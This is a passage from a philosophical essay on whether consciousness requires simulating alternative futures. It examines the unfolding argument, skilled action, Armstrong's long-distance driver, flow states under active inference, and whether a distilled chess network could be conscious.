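Suppose a man takes an umbrella to work every day. Carrying it is an inconvenience of 1 unit, so taking it makes sense if the probability of rain times the inconvenience of getting wet is more than 1. He might put the probability of rain at 50% and the inconvenience of getting wet at 3, or put them at 5% and 30. The expected inconvenience of leaving the umbrella at home is 1.5 in both cases, so either pair of estimates would explain why he takes it. But he may have no view about the weather, because he keeps the umbrella in his bag and never takes it out.

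Richens and colleagues make the same criticism of theorems that fit beliefs and utilities to behaviour. An observer may be able to assign a world model to an agent that acts completely at random, although acting at random requires no knowledge of the world. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents this kind of flexibility as a strength. It calls active inference universal because a broad class of reinforcement learning algorithms can, in theory, be rewritten in its terms. This flexibility is a problem for counterfactual depth because someone could describe an agent that only looks up stored values as minimising expected free energy over plans, even if it has never evaluated a plan.

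The description is much harder to get right if it also has to match what happens inside the agent. In Friston and colleagues' scheme, the agent keeps a separate record of expected past and future states for each plan it might follow. They connect these records with the activity of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that respond to an animal's location. A rat could behave exactly as the scheme predicts without having such records. The scheme would then describe the rat's choices correctly but be wrong about how it makes them.

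### Does a difference in process escape testing?

If a table and a planner can behave identically, a theory that ties consciousness to simulation implies that one may be conscious and the other not, even though no behavioural test could ever tell them apart. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object to theories with a similar implication. Their main targets are integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which identify consciousness with particular patterns of cause and effect among a system's parts. Both imply that a feedforward system, in which signals never loop back, can't be conscious. The argument has four premises:

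1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ultimately bases on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two systems without measuring their inner workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some inner measurement indicates consciousness, because the connection between the brain and consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

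Doerig and colleagues conclude that these theories are either false or beyond the reach of science. They imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still says the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. If a theory implies that she no longer hears anything consciously, nothing she says or does could ever be evidence for that.

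Doerig and colleagues exempt theories that define consciousness by what a system does, whatever its wiring, including predictive processing. At first, this seems to protect the process reading too. An engineer could unfold the Sokoban network by turning each round of its computation into a new set of layers. The unfolded network would still extend routes and suppress the weaker ones, so it would still simulate and compare plans.

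But a table can also reproduce the network's outputs, and a table doesn't simulate anything. If a planner replaces the recurrent system in the argument and a table replaces the feedforward one, the other premises still apply, and the process reading, as a theory of consciousness, would be either false or untestable. Global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, faces the same problem, because a table doesn't broadcast anything. The premises create this problem for almost every theory of consciousness, which is a good reason to suspect that one of the premises is wrong.

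The argument is much weaker against the process reading as a criterion for cognition or counterfactual depth. The premise about inner measurements concerns consciousness, whose physical basis is unknown. Under the process reading, researchers know what counts as simulating, so they know what to look for inside a system. Taufeeque and colleagues found competing routes inside the Sokoban network without first settling whether the network is conscious.

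The unfolding argument depends on the premise that brain activity cannot be used as evidence, which defenders of a process theory of consciousness can also challenge. Researchers could first check in people, whose reports they trust, whether signs of simulation in the brain come and go with reported experience. If the two always went together, that would be some evidence that simulation matters for consciousness, and researchers could cautiously apply the result to other systems.

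Doerig and colleagues argue that brains are recurrent because a feedforward brain would usually need far more neurons and wouldn't fit inside a skull. Brains may simulate for a similar reason, since a table of answers would be far too large. Simulation could then accompany consciousness in every human without being what makes them conscious.

In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, a later reply to critics, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) add that these theories leave consciousness with no causal power, so that nobody could trust even their own reports of experience. The equivalent objection to the process reading would be that simulation can't affect a planner's reports of experience, because a table would produce the same reports without simulating. But simulation can cause the planner's reports even if something else causes the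 table's, just as a violin's strings cause the sound in a concert hall even though a recording can produce the same sound.

Perhaps a theory of consciousness should also include conditions on how a system physically carries out its computations. The free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, allows for this because it describes a self-maintaining system's activity both as physical change and as inference about the system's surroundings. Accordingly, Wiese and Friston, in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, look for correlates of consciousness both in the dynamics of neurons and in the probabilities that neural states encode. The inferential description leaves out physical detail, so a brain and a computer could share it while working very differently, and perhaps only one of these ways of working produces consciousness.

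Living organisms differ from ordinary computers in ways that might matter for consciousness. Their computations depend heavily on their particular bodies, use little energy and help keep them alive. It is hard to see why consciousness should require energy efficiency or a close fit with one particular body. Requiring that the computations keep the system alive is more appealing, but it needs a strong assumption about the connection between life and consciousness.

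A more modest condition concerns causal flow. An organism's internal states affect its senses and muscles directly, and through them the outside world. An ordinary computer simulating the organism stores these states as values in memory, and every influence of one on another has to pass through its processor. The simulation could therefore perform the right computations without having the organism's causal structure.

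These conditions don't help separate planning from habit. An ordinary computer fails the causal-flow condition whether it runs AlphaZero's full search or only its policy network. A person satisfies it whether she is planning a new route or driving a familiar one without thinking. The condition is also directly open to the unfolding argument, because it concerns causal structure that no report could reveal. The main evidence for it is that all the creatures people already take to be conscious satisfy it, but those creatures have many other things in common.

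## Skilled and automatic action as a test of the consciousness claim

People can describe their experience, which makes them the obvious subjects for testing whether consciousness requires simulation. They also spend much of the day acting from habit or practised skill. If consciousness depended on simulating alternatives at the time, it should fade whenever they did something they no longer had to think about. The argument from habit holds that it doesn't:

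1. On the process reading, a person is conscious only while she simulates and compares alternatives, and the further ahead she simulates, the more conscious she is.
2. People acting from habit or skill often simulate little or nothing.
3. They seem as conscious as they are at other times.
4. So the process reading is wrong as a theory of consciousness.

The process reading could still be right as a criterion of cognition.

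The argument needs a person who is simulating little or nothing. A driver who no longer compares routes may still be planning dinner, in which case she meets the process condition. *Forgetting ourselves in flow* (Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about reaching for a coffee cup, which leaves a person free to plan lunch. Easy habits are therefore poor test cases. A better one would be an activity so demanding that it leaves no room for other plans, or a state in which the person is hardly thinking about anything.

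### Do experts stop planning?

Demanding skills are a good test only if experts stop planning while they perform. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) presents the view that skilful action needs no representations in the mind or brain. On this view, experience has shaped the expert to respond directly to the situation, and she deliberates only when something disrupts her. If this is right, an absorbed expert fails the content reading as well as the process reading, because she has no internal states that represent alternative futures.

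In *Cognition in Skilled Action*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) argue that cognitive processes make an important contribution to skilled action. Their theory, Mesh, holds that higher control persists in experts and works together with automatic processes. Christensen and Bicknell (2022) say in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* that this applies even to golf putting. The automatic processes make the action efficient, while the cognitive ones adapt it to the circumstances and solve new problems.

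Some skills leave more room for problem solving than others. High jumpers face the same task every time, and nearly all of them have used the same technique since the late 1960s. In competition bouldering, climbers get an unfamiliar wall and four minutes to study it and work out a strategy. Christensen and Bicknell mention one problem at the 2021 World Championships that climbers solved in six different ways.

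Christensen and Bicknell also ran a field study, with Christensen as the subject. He had ridden mountain bikes for several years, but with a beginner's technique. He changed bikes and learned a new technique from Bicknell, a very experienced rider. On rocky slopes and log crossings, he worked out adjustments as he rode and sometimes abandoned a strategy halfway through. Christensen and Bicknell argue that these adjustments were too large for automatic mechanisms and too fast for deliberation as psychologists usually describe it.

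One study shows that someone can solve problems in the middle of a fast physical action, so it is risky to infer from an expert's speed that she has stopped planning. The study can't show what experts do, because its only subject was a learner who is also an author of the theory under test.

But Mesh isn't enough to defend the process reading. Cognitive control includes monitoring a movement and directing attention, and neither requires comparing two futures. A golfer can concentrate hard on a putt without considering any other putt. The process reading also requires simulation during every conscious moment, whereas Mesh requires only that cognition contribute to the performance. A climber might choose her strategy on the ground, revise it twice on the wall and simulate nothing between those decisions. If she is fully conscious during those intervals, the argument from habit succeeds.

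### The driver who comes to

The best-known example of automatic action is a driver whom the philosopher David Armstrong described in 1968. In the passage, which Stoljar quotes in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, the driver "comes to" after a long, monotonous stretch of road and realises that he has "driven many miles without consciousness of the driving, or perhaps of anything else". Yet he has stayed on the road, and may have changed gears and braked.

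This driver seems to be planning very little, which makes him a better test case than the one planning dinner. But it isn't clear that he is conscious. If he experienced nothing for those miles, his experience disappeared along with his planning, which supports the process reading. The case supports the argument from habit only if he consciously saw the road all along.

Armstrong thought the driver perceived the road but lacked introspective consciousness, or awareness of his own mental states. Stoljar objects that the driver also wasn't paying attention to the road or the gears, which might explain the case just as well. Neither explanation implies that the driver had no experience of the road. Armstrong himself later distinguished introspective consciousness from perceptual consciousness, which is consciousness of the things one perceives.

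The driver may also have had ordinary experiences and forgotten them. When his attention returns, he can judge the last few miles only by what he remembers, and a dull road gives him little to remember. Researchers could ask him during the drive what he is experiencing, but the question would draw his attention back to the road and end the state they wanted to study.

People can also have experiences without reporting them. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, describe patients with locked-in syndrome who could not communicate at all but, after recovering, sometimes remembered what they had experienced. If these patients had also lost their memories of that time, nobody would have known that they had been conscious. The driver's blank memory is therefore weak evidence that he was unconscious, and the case is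 weak evidence for either side.

The same problem affects some of the evidence about experts. Skilled performers sometimes remember little about how they carried out a particular action, and some philosophers take this to show that higher cognition wasn't involved. But the performers may have thought about the action and then forgotten what they thought.

Armstrong also connected consciousness with simulation. Someone deciding how to get to the pub might imagine taking one route and then the other, which requires keeping track of what he has already imagined. Armstrong concluded that purposeful mental activity of this kind requires introspection. Even if he was right, his argument shows only that simulating requires consciousness. The process reading depends on the converse, that consciousness requires simulating, but a person could be aware of a headache without comparing possible actions.

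### Flow

A violinist absorbed in a concerto is a better test case than the driver, because she can usually say afterwards that she heard the music. Psychologists call her state flow. It combines intense concentration with a feeling of effortless control, and it occurs when a skilled person takes on a task that is hard but within her ability. Parvizi-Wayne, Friston and colleagues explain flow through active inference.

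On this account, flow begins when the violinist recognises a familiar setting, such as a concert hall. Her training has made her confident about what each movement will do and what she should hear, so she has little reason to act just to gain information. But small errors need immediate correction, so she gives almost all her attention to the sound and feel of playing.

The task also changes too quickly for long plans to be useful. She has learned that she will know what to do at the next moment, so uncertainty about what comes next doesn't prompt her to plan. Each sound cues the next action, and her planning horizon shrinks towards the present.

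Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues think this explains why people say they lose themselves in flow. They distinguish the sense of self as an object from that of self as a subject. Someone who pictures herself on a beach next summer is thinking of herself as an object. Flow suppresses this kind of self-awareness because it leaves no capacity for imagining other times or thinking about what sort of person one is. The violinist still has a bodily sense of being the one who plays, which may be stronger than usual.

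Flow is awkward for the graded version of the process reading. Limanowski and Friston tied the degree of consciousness to how far ahead an agent projects its own actions. Both also co-wrote the flow paper, in which this horizon shrinks sharply while the performer stays vividly aware. Her consciousness seems to change in kind without becoming fainter.

The evidence that experience continues during skilled action is fairly good. A climber interviewed for earlier research said that the right action just happens, and yet "you are more concentrated". Dancers described enjoyment and a feeling of freedom. They were also reporting from memory, but unlike the long-distance driver, they remembered a lot.

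There is less evidence that people had stopped planning during flow. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues collected no new data and rely on other researchers' interviews and brain imaging. The imaging found lower activity during flow in the default mode network, a group of brain regions involved in imagining other possibilities. But the network is also involved in autobiographical memory and thinking about oneself, so lower activity doesn't show specifically that planning has decreased.

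One dancer said that in flow she doesn't need to think a few steps ahead. She may have meant that she stops talking herself through the steps, in which case she could still be simulating them in some other way. Performers can also be wrong about what they are doing. During the mountain bike study, Christensen thought he was using a technique correctly until Bicknell pointed out that he wasn't.

The feeling of effortlessness doesn't show that evaluation has stopped either. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues adopt a measure of effort that compares the choice favoured by the present situation with the habitual one:

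$$\text{effort} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,\sigma(-\gamma G)\,\|\,E\,\big]$$

They apply this to how a performer directs her attention, but the commuter from the bridge example also illustrates it. Her habit gives the bridge a probability of 0.98. Before the roadworks, her simulation alone gives it 0.88, and the effort is about 0.12 nats. After them, her simulation gives it 0.12, and the effort rises to about 3.1 nats. She simulates both routes each time, but the choice feels easy when the simulation agrees with her habit.

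Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues hold that some evaluation continues in flow. They call flow "partially deliberative" because the performer still selects actions by their expected free energy. On their account, then, flow still involves some simulation. It challenges the claim that less depth means less consciousness, but it doesn't refute the claim that consciousness needs *some* simulation.

Performers may also plan more often than observers realise. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues cite a ballet dancer who would think, mid-dance, that she was going to "nail that coming balance". The thought interrupted her flow, but her body went on dancing. They suspect that performers move constantly in and out of flow during any long performance. A defender of the process reading could therefore say that frequent short bouts of planning keep the performer conscious. But the dancer's experience should then weaken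 between bouts, when by her own account she is most absorbed.

### Why planning and consciousness might still go together

Even if consciousness doesn't require planning, the two may be closely related. Pennartz and colleagues describe conscious experience as a survey of one's surroundings and body that combines all the senses. Pulling a hand away from a flame doesn't require such a survey, because it is a response to a single stimulus. But an animal choosing where to feed has to consider food, effort, obstacles and rivals together, and the survey makes all of these available at once.

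Pennartz and colleagues treat goal-directed behaviour as one of six indicators of consciousness, which also include episodic memory and susceptibility to illusions. They use the devaluation test to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit, and think that people perform habits with less consciousness, or perhaps none. Someone may be aware of the result of a habitual action but not of the fine movements that produce it. They don't count learning by itself as an indicator, because simple conditioning can happen during sleep or under anaesthesia.

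In one of their examples, a monkey named Helen, who had lost nearly all of her primary visual cortex, could cross a room full of obstacles and catch passing flies. But when she came across black tape stuck to the floor, she tried to pick it up, and tried again each time she returned, as if she had never seen it before. Smooth action is therefore not enough to show that an animal, or a long-distance driver, has ordinary visual experience.

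Pennartz and colleagues explicitly reject a strict connection between consciousness and complex decision-making, although the point above may seem to support the process reading. They say that consciousness supports complex decisions but is not the same as making them, and that experience continues during dreams and passive observation. The survey may have evolved to help animals plan and still remain active when they have nothing to decide.

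The link from goal-directed behaviour to consciousness is also weak. Pennartz and colleagues deny that such behaviour proves consciousness, since its definition doesn't require a conscious survey. The rat with a successor representation, for example, adjusts to the missing cheese by using a table of expected visits.

Failing the devaluation test does not show that an animal is unconscious. Adams's rats failed it only after long training, and it would be strange to conclude that the extra practice had made them less conscious. Passing the test once is evidence about what kind of animal a rat is, and it remains evidence when the rat later presses from habit. *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, which applies the same six indicators to unresponsive patients, likewise treats goal-directed behaviour as a sign of an *ability* to have conscious interests.

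### What a defender can say

A defender of the process reading can argue that simulation never stops, because the driver is still choosing where to look. If habit and planning are levels of one hierarchy, a higher level may also keep comparing possible futures while a lower one steers.

One reason to doubt this is that experienced drivers check their mirrors from habit too. Whyte and colleagues also accept that purely reactive actions, such as reflexes, need no counterfactual computation, and some of the violinist's fastest corrections may be purely reactive.

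Even if such planning never stopped, the defence would change the theory. If choosing the next glance is enough for full consciousness, looking further ahead no longer explains why a vegan is more conscious than a simpler creature. The simulation would also have little to do with what the person experiences. The violinist hears an entire concerto, but she might be comparing only two slightly different bow angles.

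Another defence limits the theory to self-consciousness. This fits the account of flow well, because the sense of oneself as an object fades when planning does. But Friston says in his essay that self-consciousness is necessary for consciousness. If he means the ability to think of oneself as something with a future, this claim has to change, because the violinist remains conscious while she isn't thinking of herself that way. If he means a bodily sense of being the one who acts, the violinist keeps this with almost no planning horizon, so temporal depth doesn't explain it. In either case, the theory would no longer explain what makes a creature conscious.

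The capacity reading is a simpler solution because it requires only that the driver and the violinist can plan, whether or not they are planning now. It abandons the process reading but keeps the connection between consciousness and counterfactual depth, and it is close to what Whyte and colleagues already say about individual beliefs.

Dreamless sleep remains a problem for the consciousness claim. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues distinguish an organism's general capacity to imagine other times from its real-time ability to do so, and they say that flow reduces only the latter. But sleep reduces the real-time ability too. If consciousness requires only the general capacity, a dreamless sleeper should be conscious, and if it requires the full real-time ability, a violinist's consciousness should fade during flow.

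A defender could propose an intermediate requirement based on how easily planning can restart. A badly wrong note makes the violinist start planning again immediately, because she has been following the music and can use what she knows about it, whereas the sleeper has to wake up first. This distinction is sensible, but it depends mainly on whether the person has an up-to-date model of her situation. That model might be what makes her conscious, and the ability to plan might only be a useful consequence of it. Pennartz and colleagues hold a very similar view.

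It is also unclear how an unused ability could affect present experience. Suppose a violinist is playing a passage without using her planning system, and a surgeon disconnects that system for ten seconds without changing any other activity in her brain. On the capacity reading, she would stop being conscious for those ten seconds, even though nothing she was doing had changed. A defender of that reading can accept this, since dispositional theories of consciousness have similar implications, but it is hard to believe.

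### Why these defences don't carry over to a distilled network

The defences above rely on facts about the driver that have no counterpart in a chess network. They therefore don't support the argument that if a driver can be conscious while acting from a compiled policy, a chess network with a compiled policy could be conscious too.

The driver may be planning at another level, or deciding where to look. A distilled chess network that outputs one move has no higher level that keeps planning while its policy runs, and it can't choose what input it receives. Any simulation would have to happen within its single pass, and interpretability researchers haven't yet shown that even Leela's network compares futures step by step.

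Limiting the theory to self-consciousness doesn't support the claim that the chess network has experiences either. The limited theory allows that the driver has experiences, and there are independent reasons to think she does, since she is human and can describe what she saw. There is no such evidence for the network, and a theory that doesn't cover basic experience gives no reason to attribute any to it.

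The capacity defence fails for the network because the network cannot plan. If the road ahead closes, the driver can start comparing routes again using a model she already has. The network can only output its best guess, even in a position it misjudges, unless someone adds a search procedure.

The defence also applies to some artificial agents. Hashash and colleagues' simulated car plans only when something unexpected happens, so it has a dormant planner much as the driver does. Anyone who thinks this ability is sufficient for consciousness has to accept that the car is conscious, even though its world has only 64 states. It is more plausible to treat the ability as one requirement among several, and Pennartz and colleagues' survey of body and surroundings is a reasonable candidate for another.

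Pennartz and colleagues go further and argue that an ordinary feedforward network has no place for an internal model, so it can't have a survey at all. The later findings about look-ahead in Leela's network show that their claim about internal models is too strong. But a representation of a few future chess moves is far from a survey of a body and its surroundings. Pennartz and colleagues also warn against judging a machine by one impressive performance, since engineers can program a robot to kick a ball into a goal. They recommend watching a machine for a long time, in changing conditions, to see whether it can improvise.
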